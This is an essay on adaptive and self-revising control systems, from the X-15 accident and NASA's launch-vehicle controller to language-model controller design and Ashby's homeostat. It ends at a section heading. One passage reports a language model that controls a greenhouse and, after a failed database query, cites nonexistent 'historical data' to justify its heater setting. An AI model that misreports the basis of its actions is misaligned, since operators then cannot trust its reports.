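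The MH-96 thus adjusted its gain according to the size of the oscillation, which was often misleading. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical linkage could hide the oscillation, so the gain stayed at its maximum after thicker air had made the tail surfaces powerful again. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements made the gain fall when it didn't need to. NASA found that the gain was away from its critical value most of the time, usually without the pilot noticing. On two flights, large commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose past the critical value and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

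On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 to about 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc. The motor had not been used on a high-altitude flight before, and management had not required environmental tests of equipment that didn't count as flight-critical. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

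Twenty-one seconds after the noise started, Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. He then rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. The jets were working only intermittently. The MH-96 switched them on when its gain was high, which normally meant that the tail surfaces were no longer effective, so noise that lowered the gain could also have switched the jets off. At 10:32:28 Adams reported that he had lost the automatic damping in pitch and roll.

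People on the ground had several signs of trouble by then. The telemetry had become erratic when the arcing began, and one controller noticed that it disagreed with the radar. Another told the flight controller that Adams was having a control problem. The flight controller acknowledged Adams's reports but kept assuring him that he was on track and looking good. Radar could support the claim that he was on track, because in such thin air an aircraft keeps to its path whichever way its nose points. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board later recommended a heading indicator for the control room.

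At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the jets with his left hand. He should then have disengaged the MH-96, and the evidence suggests that he forgot. His main attitude display was in a special mode that pilots seldom used, but he moved the controls as if it were in the normal mode, so he was probably misreading it. He didn't correct the drift of the nose. At 10:34:01 he radioed that he was in a spin, and the next message from the ground was about the experiment and its camera.

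After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the tail surfaces back and forth to the limits of their travel, at their top speed of 26 degrees a second. The oscillation continued for 17 seconds, until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues describe the accident as the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014).

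### Explaining the accident

Later analysts have disagreed about how much of this to blame on adaptation. In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. NASA's engineers reviewed the accident again in 2014, and two of them, Orr and Dennehy, published another analysis in 2017.

| Analysis | Approach | Main finding |
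|---|---|---|
| Dydek and colleagues | Simulation of a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface | The adaptation was inadequate for so large a change in the plant |
| Orr and Dennehy | Engineering analysis of the loss of control | Adaptation was not a cause; a latent design error took effect when the actuators reached their maximum speed |
| Barshi and colleagues | Review of the radio calls, the telemetry and the pilot's display | Neither the aircraft nor ground control alerted the pilot to the possible control problems and false data |

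In the simulation, the damaged aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, as X-15-3 had done, and later entered a spinning dive while the gain oscillated. Dydek and colleagues conclude that the available gains could not cope with the changed aircraft, which would mean that the fundamental hypothesis was false for it. The MH-96 adjusted one gain for each axis of rotation, but a weak control surface on one side makes pitch and roll interfere with each other.

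The 80 per cent figure was an assumption, however. Dydek and colleagues had no flight-recorded data and worked from a transcript of the radio calls. They say only that the electrical disturbance could have caused such a loss. Their simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It also used an automatic program in place of the pilot, so it couldn't model the pilot misreading a display. The matching drift in heading is weak evidence that the surface had lost effectiveness, since uncorrected yaw from the wing-rocking would look much the same.

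*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces the loss of control to a combination of electrical, control-system and instrument failures, which also affected the pilot's decisions. Because the NASA engineers worked from reconstructed flight data, their account is better founded than one that begins with an assumed failure.

Orr and Dennehy's finding and the human-factors review, in which Barshi and colleagues say that oscillations induced by the MH-96 destroyed the aircraft, can both be true, because a controller can cause an oscillation without its adaptation loop being at fault. Suppose a tail surface swings smoothly through 15 degrees each way. If it repeats the swing more often than about every 3.6 seconds, it has to move faster than 26 degrees a second, which the actuator can't do. The surface then falls behind its command, and a correction that should damp the motion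 arrives late enough to amplify it. A fixed-gain controller could cause the same problem if its gain were high enough.

The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, which made matters worse. NASA reported in 1971 that, just after the spin, saturation in one axis had removed control from the other.

Dydek and colleagues also tested a modern adaptive controller on their simulated failure, and it completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely. The simulation doesn't support so broad a claim. The new design handles weakened surfaces and limits on how far they can turn. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) presents a later version that also handles these limits, but Orr and Dennehy's explanation concerns how fast the surfaces could turn. Better adaptation also would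 not have corrected a misread instrument or prompted Adams to abandon the experiments.

In their human-factors review, Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of malfunction. They also conclude that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the final oscillation. The accident board and others had speculated that Adams suffered from spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that it impaired his flying during the climb or the experiments.

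### Adaptation within narrow limits

NASA returned to the MH-96's idea for the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket for crewed missions. In Orr and VanZwieten's *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, a conventional controller with scheduled gains does the ordinary work, and adaptation only multiplies its output by a number kₜ. With the limits NASA chose, kₜ stays between 0.5 and 2. It is the sum of a fixed 0.5 and an adaptive part k, which changes at the rate

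dk/dt = c₁(1 − k/1.5)e² − c₂ky − c₃(kₜ − 1)

The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the weights of the three terms. The variable e measures how far the rocket departs from a reference model, and y measures the strength of rapid oscillation in the steering command. The first term raises the gain when the rocket responds poorly, and falls to zero as k approaches its limit of 1.5. The second lowers the gain when the command oscillates. The third, called leakage, pulls kₜ back to 1, the setting at which the conventional controller acts alone.

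The MH-96 raised its gain whenever it detected no oscillation, so it kept pushing toward the edge of stability. In the new law, only a tracking error can raise kₜ above 1, not a lack of oscillation. The limits of 0.5 and 2 come from ordinary design practice, since engineers already require a rocket's control loop to tolerate a halving or doubling of its gain.

VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017), in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, tested the design in standard simulations that varied about 450 properties of the rocket and its surroundings. Adaptation made little difference in these, as intended. When they pushed the simulated rocket towards instability, it tolerated on average 5 decibels more error in the loop's gain (a factor of about 1.8) with adaptation than without, but slightly less delay. In one of the 48 severe cases they also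 built, the conventional gains were too low to keep the rocket stable, and adaptation raised the gain until only a small, steady oscillation remained.

NASA tested a prototype on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's sluggish response on more than 100 simulated ascents. *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues, reports that the system suppressed an unstable vibration in the fighter's structure.

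The stability proof covers less than the tests do. It applies to a modified version of the first and third terms, and omits the second term, which responds to oscillation, as well as the limits on the gain and the actuators. VanZwieten and colleagues therefore rely on simulation for those parts, and acknowledge that the controller could fail in ways nobody has thought to simulate.

When Orr and VanZwieten described the design in 2012, they attributed the X-15 failure to saturated electronics that had hidden the oscillation from the gain changer. Digital filters don't saturate this way. The 2017 analysis instead attributed the failure to the speed of the actuators. The new design also offers some protection against that problem, because it lowers the gain when a saturated actuator makes the command oscillate.

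Adapting kₜ wouldn't help with a reversed actuator, because kₜ is always positive and can't change the direction of a command. On the miswired tank, a large error would raise kₜ towards 2 and nearly double a command that was already wrong. The limit on kₜ keeps adaptation from more than doubling the command, but somebody still has to find the crossed wires.

### What an error can reveal about its cause

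A program could have found the crossed wires before adapting anything by raising the command by 10 for six minutes. The water should then end up about half a degree warmer than it otherwise would. If it ends up half a degree colder, the actuator is reversed. The test works because it measures how the output responds to a known change, while the size of the gap shows only that something is wrong.

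Rohrs's plant would pass the same test. A slow change in the command moves the output in the expected direction, and the reversal appears only when the command oscillates several times faster than an engineer would normally try. The test can therefore reveal fast omitted dynamics only if the designer already suspects them.

Designers can also build knowledge of a possible cause into the adaptation law itself. The modern controller that Dydek and colleagues tested uses the known limits of the actuators to calculate how much of the error comes from saturation. It subtracts that share and adapts only to the rest, so it doesn't keep adjusting the gains in response to an error that no gain could remove. It can do this because the designers gave it a model of saturation. It would still adjust the gains in response to an error whose cause it has no model of.

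A small error is poor evidence that the assumptions are true. On X-15-3, pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the adaptive gain made up for the loss. Some pilots were also uneasy that the controller cancelled the small changes in balance that normally confirm the landing gear has moved. On the last flight, the useful evidence came from two warning lights, a disagreement between telemetry and radar, and a ground controller's remark that the pilot was having trouble. The MH-96's gain changer received none of this evidence, because its only input was the signal that drove the tail surfaces.

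## Replacing the algorithm and revising its theory

Adaptation fails on the tank with crossed wires because it changes the gains a little at a time, and every change makes control worse. A system that also stored a controller designed for a reversed heater could switch to it. This is a small revision, since an engineer wrote both controllers beforehand. In larger revisions, the system builds a new model of the plant from data or, in recent experiments, has a language model write the controller.

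### Switching between stored controllers

In the 1990s Stephen Morse, Kumpati Narendra, Jeyendran Balakrishnan and other control engineers worked out how a program can choose among stored controllers. In the usual arrangement, described by Landau and colleagues, the program holds several models of the plant, each paired with a controller that suits it. Each model receives the same commands as the plant and predicts the plant's output. A supervisor compares the predictions with the measurements and selects the controller paired with the most accurate model.

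The tank's supervisor can use two models, one with b = 0.5 and controller gains of 4 and 2, the other with b = −0.5 and controller gains of −4 and −2. The wires are crossed, the water is at 30 degrees, and the first controller is sending a command of 60. The first model predicts that the water will stay at 30, and the second predicts that it will cool by about a degree in the next minute. When the thermometer reads 29 a minute later, the supervisor switches to the second controller. The adaptation law had responded to the same cooling by increasing the command.

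One bad prediction could be an accident, so the supervisor scores each model i on its whole record:

Jᵢ(t) = αεᵢ²(t) + β Σ e^(−λ(t−j)) εᵢ²(j)

Here εᵢ(j) is the model's prediction error at reading j, and the sum runs over all readings up to the present one, t. The weight α applies to the latest error and β to the history, while λ sets how quickly old errors fade. When λ and the ratio α/β are large, the supervisor reacts quickly to real changes in the plant, but also to passing disturbances. Small values prevent these false alarms but delay the response to real changes.

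Noise can also make the models' ranking change back and forth. When the water has stayed at one temperature all night, models with quite different values of a and b predict it almost equally well, so thermometer noise determines which one ranks first.

Flicker can do harm because switching between two good controllers can give bad control. For example, suppose a loop's state consists of two numbers, p and q. Under controller A, the next p is 2q and the next q is 0. Under controller B, the next p is 0 and the next q is 2p. Either controller on its own brings both numbers to zero within two steps. But if the loop starts with p = 1 and q = 0 and alternates between the controllers, B first, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), with the nonzero number doubling at every step.

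The supervisor therefore needs a delay, a margin, or both. A minimum delay between switches, known as a dwell time, keeps each controller active long enough for its stability to take effect. In the example, two steps are enough. With a margin, known as hysteresis, the supervisor switches to another controller only if its score is clearly better, say by 10 per cent. Landau and colleagues cite a theorem that for any set of stable linear loops, some dwell time is long enough to make switching safe. They also note that too long a delay keeps the wrong controller active, and that the analysis covers rare, abrupt changes in the plant but not frequent ones.

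They tried the method on a flexible transmission, a laboratory drive whose behaviour changes with the number of disks loaded on one of its pulleys. In one set of simulations, the load rose from zero to twelve disks and fell again, staying constant for at least 20 seconds at a time. Seven stored models gave better tracking than two, but more than seven added little because each controller was robust enough to handle neighbouring loads. Two stored models and one adaptive model did almost as well as seven stored ones. Switching quickly found a model close to the right one, and adaptation then refined it.

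The method depends on having a good model in the store. The supervisor chooses the model with the lowest score, even when all of them predict badly. If the tank has the heavy heating block, neither of the two stored models is right, and the supervisor may settle on the less bad one or keep switching between them. A designer could guard against this by setting a limit that the lowest score must not exceed.

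### Ruling out controllers that nobody has tried

Another approach is unfalsified control, which Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao of the University of Southern California published in full in 1997. In *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, they call a controller unfalsified if the data recorded so far don't contradict the claim that it meets its specification. The method needs no model of the plant, and data recorded under one controller can rule out another that has never run.

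Suppose the candidates all have the form

u = K(r − y)

and differ only in K. The record contains a command u = 2 and an output y = 1. For each candidate, ask which target would have made it send exactly this command. Rearranging the rule gives r = y + u/K.

With K = 1, the target would have been 3. If this controller had been running with that target, it would have sent the same command, the plant would have responded in the same way, and the error would have been 3 − 1 = 2. With K = 4, the target would have been 1.5 and the error 0.5. If the specification limits the error to 1, the record rules out K = 1 but not K = 4. For any positive K the error is 2/K, so this one pair of numbers rules out every positive K below 2. In practice the calculation uses a stretch of data, because a plant's output also depends on earlier commands.

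A value of K can survive the data without having been tested. K = 100 also survives, with an error of only 0.02, but such a strong reaction might make a real plant unstable, and the record contains no evidence about that. Designers therefore limit the controller's effort. If the command may be at most 1.5 times the target, the same data rule out every K above 6, leaving only values from 2 to 6.

Now suppose the heater weakens, and it takes a command of 6 to hold the output at 1. K must then be at least 6 to keep the error within 1, but the effort limit still requires K to be at most 2, so no candidate meets both requirements.

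This differs from a poor performance score, which further tuning might improve. When every candidate has failed, no value of K can meet the specification on these data, so there's no point in searching among them any longer. At least one of the premises is wrong:

- The plant may need a repair.
- The sensor may be faulty, in which case the heater may be fine.
- The specification may ask for more than the plant can do.
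- A controller of another form may be able to do what these can't.

The record doesn't show which premise to give up. If the heater really has become this weak, no rule of any form could meet both limits for large targets, and a person has to decide whether to repair it or relax a limit. An operator may know at once that the thermometer is unreliable. It is therefore principled to call a human when the last candidate fails, because that point doesn't depend on an arbitrary level of confidence. The system can also send the operator the exact readings that ruled out the last candidates.

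Calling the operator would be an addition to the method, since Safonov and Tsao describe a controller that "modifies itself whenever a new piece of data invalidates" the one in use. The addition would still miss some cases in which a person's information matters. For example, a controller that holds a faulty thermometer's reading exactly on target will never be ruled out, however hot the water is. A designer also still has to supply the candidates and the limits, although the elimination itself is very general. USC's *Unfalsified Control Theory*, an overview page by Safonov, has the subtitle "Towards a Grand Unified Theory of Adaptive Control" and lists automatic tuning of PID controllers among its design studies.

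### Building a new model of the plant

If every stored controller fails because the model behind them lacks something, the system needs a new model. In 1986 Karl Johan Åström, J. J. Anton and Karl-Erik Årzén proposed expert control. They pointed out that the control law is only part of the program in an industrial controller. The program also contains a lot of logic, based on engineers' experience, for starting up, changing modes and handling problems. They suggested moving this logic into an expert system, a program that reasons with explicit if–then rules. It would choose among ordinary numerical algorithms for control, for estimating models and for monitoring the loop.

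One rule for the tank might be to use the model that includes a heating block if the water keeps warming for several minutes after the heater goes off. This would change the structural assumptions, but the engineer who wrote the rule must already have thought of heating blocks. Explicit rules are useful in practice because an operator can read them, and because a rule can end in a question to the operator as easily as in a command to the plant.

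NASA's Learn-to-Fly project, which flew small uncrewed aircraft in the 2010s, automated more of the modelling. Engineers normally test a new aircraft at length in wind tunnels and simulations before they design its controller. A Learn-to-Fly aircraft instead moved its control surfaces in small, designed patterns during flight, and a program fitted a model of the aerodynamic forces to the response. The program chose the model's terms and estimated their coefficients, and the flight controller used the resulting model. The program could revise the aerodynamic model but not the laws of motion.

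More general programs search for a plant's equations from a less specific starting point. In a widely used method that Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, the user supplies a library of candidate terms. The program finds the combination that best fits the data, deletes the terms with small coefficients, and refits the rest, repeating until only a few remain.

Take the tank with the heavy block, and let v be the heating effect of the block, which follows the command with a lag of twenty minutes, or a third of an hour:

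dv/dt = 3(u − v) and dy/dt = −y + 0.5v

The program has records of the command and the water temperature, but not of v. Suppose its library contains y, dy/dt, u, y² and yu, and it looks for a formula for the second derivative of y. With good data it should find

d²y/dt² = −4(dy/dt) − 3y + 1.5u

and discard the other two terms. This is exactly what you get by eliminating v from the two equations above. The program has found the missing stage, and an engineer or another program can now design a controller that allows for it.

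However, it has not found the block. If the heater acted at once, as the original model assumed, and the thermometer took twenty minutes to respond, the readings would obey the same equation with the same three coefficients. The difference matters when the temperature is rising, because the water is then hotter than a slow thermometer's reading. As with the cooling coil and the faulty thermometer, telling the two cases apart requires outside information.

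The library also limits what the program can find. If the user had asked only for a formula for dy/dt in terms of y and u, every such formula would have been wrong, because the water's rate of warming also depends on the block's temperature. The program would have returned whichever one fit best. A large remaining error might have revealed the problem, but somebody would still have had to think of adding the second derivative.

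### A proof that removed an assumption

Engineers sometimes change a theory without any new data. The stability proofs of around 1980 assumed that the designer knows which way the actuator pushes, and adaptive control without that knowledge looked impossible to many. Morse raised the question in a simple form. Take a plant that runs away by itself,

dy/dt = y + bu

where b can be any number except zero, positive or negative. Is there a smooth control law that brings y to zero for every such b? In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum proved that there is. A simplified version, now common in textbooks, is

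u = k²(cos k)y and dk/dt = y²

The number k never shrinks, and it grows as long as y isn't zero. As k grows, the factor k² cos k swings between positive and negative values of increasing size. So the controller pushes one way, then the other, harder each time, until a push in the right direction is strong enough.

To see why this must succeed, follow the quantity ½y². Its rate of change is (1 + bk² cos k)y², and since y² is the rate at which k grows, you can add up the changes over k instead of over time. Starting from k = 0 and an initial output y₀, the result is

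½y² = ½y₀² + k + b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k)

If k grew without limit, the term bk² sin k would outweigh all the others and eventually make the right-hand side negative, whether b is positive or negative, since the sine takes both signs. But the left-hand side is half of a square and can't be negative. So k must stop at some finite value, which it can do only if y goes to zero.

With y₀ = 1 and b = 0.5, k settles at about 3.3, and the output climbs to about 2.3 before it dies away. With b = −0.5, k settles at about 6.3, and the output peaks at about 5.5. The output overshoots because the controller tries the wrong direction. On a real plant, sensor noise would also keep k growing slowly after the output had settled, so the controller would eventually try the wrong direction again. The proof was more useful for showing what adaptive control requires than for designing industrial controllers.

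Nussbaum's result changed the theory in a way that none of the programs above could, since Learn-to-Fly and the equation finders replace one model with another. Nussbaum showed that an assumption thought to be necessary wasn't, so engineers could consider controllers they would previously have dismissed. He also proved that the assumption is necessary if the control law can use only ratios of polynomials.

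### Language models that design controllers

Language models can write code and are trained on much of the control literature, so they can in principle propose controllers of any form. Most published systems use them before the controller goes into service. A person describes the plant, the model proposes a design, a simulator tests it, and the model tries again.

*AgenticControl* (Narimani and Emami, 2025) divides this work among several language-model agents that propose settings, criticise the results and decide when to stop. The system was tested on four simulated plants, including an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. For the pendulum, the agents began with a PID controller. Over 44 attempts, in which they changed the permitted range of the gains ten times, they reduced the mean squared error from 0.48 to 0.27, still above the target of 0.25.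 The system then switched to full state feedback, a rule that responds to the pendulum's angle and its speed. The error fell to 0.253, practically the same as the 0.2529 from a standard optimal design method.

The system replaced the form of the algorithm when tuning wasn't enough, but it took the next form on a list of five that Narimani and Emami had written in advance so that others could reproduce the tests. In the harder simulations, the final controller missed the error target, with errors of 0.33 under measurement noise and 0.43 with an uncertain model. The optimal method did no better with noise and only slightly better with uncertainty. This suggests that the target was out of reach for that type of controller, and an engineer could have asked whether the target was sensible.

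*AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more freedom. The model turns a written request into a mathematical specification, chooses a type of controller and writes the code. An ordinary optimisation program then chooses the final numbers, using a search range and a measure of success set by the model. The test set had 50 design tasks in each of six categories. For three of those categories, the table gives the share of tasks in which the controller met every requirement in simulation. ControlAgent is an earlier language-model system, and PIDtune is a conventional tuning program.

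| Plant | AI Control Scientist | ControlAgent | PIDtune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order, stable | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| Second-order, unstable | 90% | 74% | 12% |
| Higher-order | 74% | 54% | 50% |

Without the optimisation program, the pass rate fell sharply on the harder plants, so the division of labour matters. The pass rate also depended on the language model. On unstable second-order plants, a model with 8 billion parameters passed 74 per cent of the tasks, and one with 235 billion passed 98 per cent. On higher-order plants, about a quarter of the designs failed even with the largest model.

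A pass also means only that the design met the requirements the simulator checked. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, the plant would naturally take several seconds to respond, but the controller makes it settle in 0.1 seconds. That speed would require a command that peaks at about 300 times the level needed to hold the output steady afterwards. The reported results cover overshoot, settling time and final error, but not the size of the command. An engineer who knew the actuator would probably have objected to a command that large.

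### Language models on running plants

Other systems use the language model while the plant is running. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, used one to respond to faults in two simulated plants. Conventional software detects the fault. The language model receives a description of the plant's equipment, operating states and limits, and proposes a way to recover. A digital twin, a simulation of the plant, tests the proposal. Fixed rules then check the result against the safety limits. If it fails, the language model receives the reasons and proposes another recovery. The language model changes the controllers' targets or switches equipment on and off, but doesn't alter the control laws.

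The first plant mixes liquids from several tanks. GPT-4.1-mini recovered it from five kinds of fault in every run, taking about half a minute each time. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, succeeded in only 5 of 10 runs with a worn pump and 6 of 10 with a faulty sensor. In the worn-pump runs, the planning step correctly chose a route that bypassed the pump, but a later step switched the pump on anyway.

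The second plant is a chemical reactor with three PID loops.

| Fault in the reactor | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt reduces heat transfer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Pump loses strength | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve sticks near its closed position | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With the stuck valve, GPT-4o-mini never recovered once its first proposal had failed. Vyas and colleagues explain that a model that can't locate the fault may keep making plausible suggestions that don't apply. When the attempts run out, control passes to an automatic safety system. At that point, as when unfalsified control eliminates its last candidate, the system has evidence that its own resources are inadequate, but the design sends the problem to more software.

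Even a successful recovery can involve a decision that a person should make. When dirt reduced the heat transfer in the reactor, the temperature kept rising even as the cooling valve opened further. The language model solved the problem by reducing the feed, which also reduced production. The checks confirmed that the plan was safe, but the choice between running at reduced output and stopping to clean the reactor depends on the owners' goals.

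Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, went further and replaced the controller with the language model. It set the power of two laboratory heaters, one of which had a fan blowing on it, to keep their average temperature on target. They call its performance similar to that of a PID controller, but its average error with GPT-3.5 was larger, at 1.03 degrees against 0.76 for PID on the real heaters and 0.62 against 0.21 in simulation. On the real system, the model took an average of 34 seconds to decide, while the temperatures kept changing. It also made physics mistakes. In one calculation it ignored the heat that escapes to the surroundings, and in another series its prediction was 3.3 degrees too high after half a minute.

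The failures in these tests show little about what stronger language models could do, since the experiments used small or old ones. A failure in a greenhouse is more instructive because it concerns missing information. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, had GPT-4o control the heater and fan of a small greenhouse with a live plant in it. In one version, the model could query a database of earlier runs. Once, the query failed and returned no measurements, but the model still set the heater to 75 per cent, switched on the fan, and cited "historical data" as the reason. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a quick look at the query log and the explanation exposes the failure, but someone has to look, because the system raised no alarm.

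None of the four systems in the next table asked a human for help during its tests.

| Study | What the language model supplied | When | What checked it | If nothing passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narimani and Emami | Gains for controllers from a list | Before use | Simulator | Next controller on the list, or a near miss |
| Wang and colleagues | Controller code and search ranges | Before use | Code checks and simulator | Best design found |
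| Vyas and colleagues | New targets and equipment commands | While running | Digital twin and fixed safety rules | Automatic safety system |
| Vyas and Mercangöz | Heater power | While running | Temperature and power checks | Best action found |

Vyas and Mercangöz's general design hands control to "a conservative fallback policy or a human operator" when the attempts run out. In the heater tests, the system instead applied the best action it had. In the doctoral thesis *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) reports that language-model agents automated much of the manual work in several production prototypes, but lists the need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as a limitation.

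### Search within a fixed theory

A sceptic could reply that none of these systems revises its theory. People wrote the list of controllers, the library of terms and the rules of the expert system, and the machine only searches among them. On this view, a supervisor and its stored controllers make up one larger algorithm that never changes, and switching controllers only changes a parameter.

*Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) clearly supports the sceptic's case. It describes a small language model trained to control the temperature of a simulated room. A validator checks each of the model's actions against a fixed set of expert rules and rejects any that differ. After too many rejections, it applies the action the rules prescribe. Over 15,000 simulated steps, the model's actions matched the rules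 91.5 per cent of the time. This may be a useful way to teach a model to follow instructions, but it can't produce a better controller than the rules, because the validator would reject any improvement.

The usual answer is that the size of the space matters. An engineer can examine two stored controllers one by one, but a library of 20 terms allows more than a million different equations, and the number of possible programs is vastly greater. No designer has considered them all, so the operator may find the plant running under a rule that no person has examined. The sceptic's argument would also apply to Nussbaum, who worked within ordinary calculus and didn't change it. If his proof counts as a revision of control theory, then working inside a larger fixed framework can't by itself disqualify a machine.

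The size of the space matters less than whether it contains the kind of structure that the old theory lacked. There are infinitely many values of K, but every one gives a proportional controller. There are also infinitely many ratios of polynomials, but Nussbaum proved that none of them solves Morse's problem, while a formula with a cosine does.

The system also needs a test that can recognise such a structure, and here the language-model systems are weaker than their freedom to write code suggests. They test their proposals in a simulator built from someone's model of the plant. If the simulator of the tank leaves out the heating block, the test will favour controllers that ignore the block, however inventive the code. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their digital twin can check responses only to faults that someone has already modelled. Equation discovery and unfalsified control choose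 from a much narrower range of algorithms and models, but they test candidates against records from the plant itself, which can show that the designer's assumptions are wrong. No system in the language-model studies corrected its simulator in response to a mismatch with a real plant.

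## What stepping outside the software could mean

The complaint that a machine only searches the space its designers gave it has a more general form, which doesn't depend on the size of the space:

1. A system's software, together with its inputs, produces everything the system does.
2. To step outside the software is to do something that the software and the inputs don't produce.
3. So no system can step outside its software.

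The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but "software" can mean several things. If we choose the meaning that makes the first premise hard to dispute, the conclusion becomes much less interesting.

### Does the software produce everything?

Suppose that at noon the tank's program replaces its control rule, u = 4r − 2y, with one it has worked out from the morning's data. The software running that morning produced the new rule, which then controls the heater for the afternoon. The first premise can be true at every moment without any single control rule governing the whole day.

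Even if the real software is the part that writes the rules and stays the same, as a defender of the argument will say, it may limit behaviour very little. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, a fixed program that reads a description of any other program and carries it out. If the tank's program runs whatever rule the operator types in, its software and inputs still produce everything it does, as the premise requires, but almost all the content comes from the operator.

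Another difficulty is that a processor follows its program only if the electronics work as intended. Cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory, and one flipped bit can turn a stored 2 into a 6. If that number is the multiplier of y, the water settles at 15 degrees instead of 30, a result caused by neither the program nor the thermometer's readings.

You can defend the premise by counting the cosmic ray as an input and the electronics as part of the software. It then means that everything the system does has causes in the machine or its surroundings. That is surely true, but stepping outside the software would then mean doing something without any such cause. An operator can't do that either, because what brains and senses do also has causes.

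### Hofstadter on jumping out of the system

Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about self-reference and the mind, made the phrase "jumping out of the system" popular. One of its examples is a program in a Canadian computer chess tournament that was the weakest entrant but could recognise a hopeless position and resign, while the others played on to checkmate. Hofstadter points out that this program could leave "the system" if that means making moves in a chess game, but not if it means whatever the programmers had told the computer to do.

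He also challenges the reader to turn the string MI into MU using four rules. One rule doubles everything after the M, another replaces three consecutive I's with a U, and the other two only add or remove U's. A program that only applies the rules could go on producing strings forever, but a person soon gets suspicious and starts thinking about the rules themselves. The number of I's begins at 1 and changes only by doubling or by losing three, so it can never become a multiple of three. MU has no I's, and zero is a multiple of three, so the task is impossible.

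Hofstadter regards this ability to step back from a task and survey it as a mark of intelligence. But a program can do this too if it has the rules as data. It could look for remainders that none of the four rules can change, and it would soon find this one.

Hofstadter doubts that a program or a person can step completely outside itself. A program can modify itself, he writes, but "it cannot violate its own instructions", so it changes some parts of itself by obeying others. People can see themselves in mirrors, films and other people's descriptions, but he thinks they "cannot quite break out" of their own skins.

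In a later book he shortened the phrase to "jootsing" and called the process endless. But Rickles, in *The 'No-Jootsing Theorem' and the Nature of Consciousness*, argues that it has a hard limit. To consider itself, a mind has to separate the part that looks from the part it looks at, so the part that looks is always left out. Rickles derives this from a contested theory in which mind and matter are two aspects of a deeper reality. Even without that theory, the problem has a practical version. When a program records its own state, the recording changes that state.

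### Four senses that are possible

If a system cannot completely escape its software, "stepping outside" it can still mean several useful things. The table lists four, along with what the system still depends on in each case.

| Sense | Example on the tank | What the system still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting its own code | The program replaces its rule with one of another form | The code that makes the replacement |
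| Representing its own algorithm as an object | The program calculates that, with the lid off, its rule will leave the water at 24 degrees | The code that does the calculation |
| Judging the algorithm by a standard it doesn't contain | A separate meter forces a change of rule when the heater uses too much electricity | The limit that someone set on the meter |
| Being affected by things its description leaves out | Steam gets into a circuit board and shifts the heater command | The physics of the board |

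A system can step outside its software in one sense without doing so in another. A machine can rewrite itself without representing anything, and steam can affect a controller that can't detect it.

### A machine that changes its own wiring

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It has no code, so its wiring serves as its algorithm. Four units each carry a pivoted magnet, and the position of each magnet controls a current that flows to all four units. These currents move the magnets, which either settle near the middle or swing to the ends of their range, depending on the strength and direction of the connections.

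Each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position sets the unit's connections to values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch doesn't move while the magnet stays near the middle. If the magnet goes past a limit, a relay closes and the switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet stays within bounds. The four switches allow 25⁴, or 390,625, wirings.

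Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the homeostat's equivalent of the tank's crossed wires. The magnets became unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a wiring that was stable with the connection reversed. The homeostat succeeded where gradual adaptation fails because its next wiring didn't have to resemble the last one.

This is both rewriting and judgement by an outside standard. The wiring determines how the magnets move, but the limit on how far they may go is in the relay. Ashby wanted to explain how an animal such as a kitten learns to keep a comfortable distance from a fire. He thought that heredity sets limits for a few essential variables, such as body temperature, and that the nervous system keeps changing until behaviour holds them within those limits.

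The standard is outside the algorithm but still inside the machine. The homeostat has no way to check whether its limits are sensible, and it will keep any wiring that holds the magnets still, even a useless one. It also has no way to tell which wiring to try next. If one wiring in two is stable, it needs two tries on average. If only one in a thousand is, and each try takes three seconds, it needs about 50 minutes on average, which is too long for most plants to be out of control.

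### A language that can inspect its own interpreter

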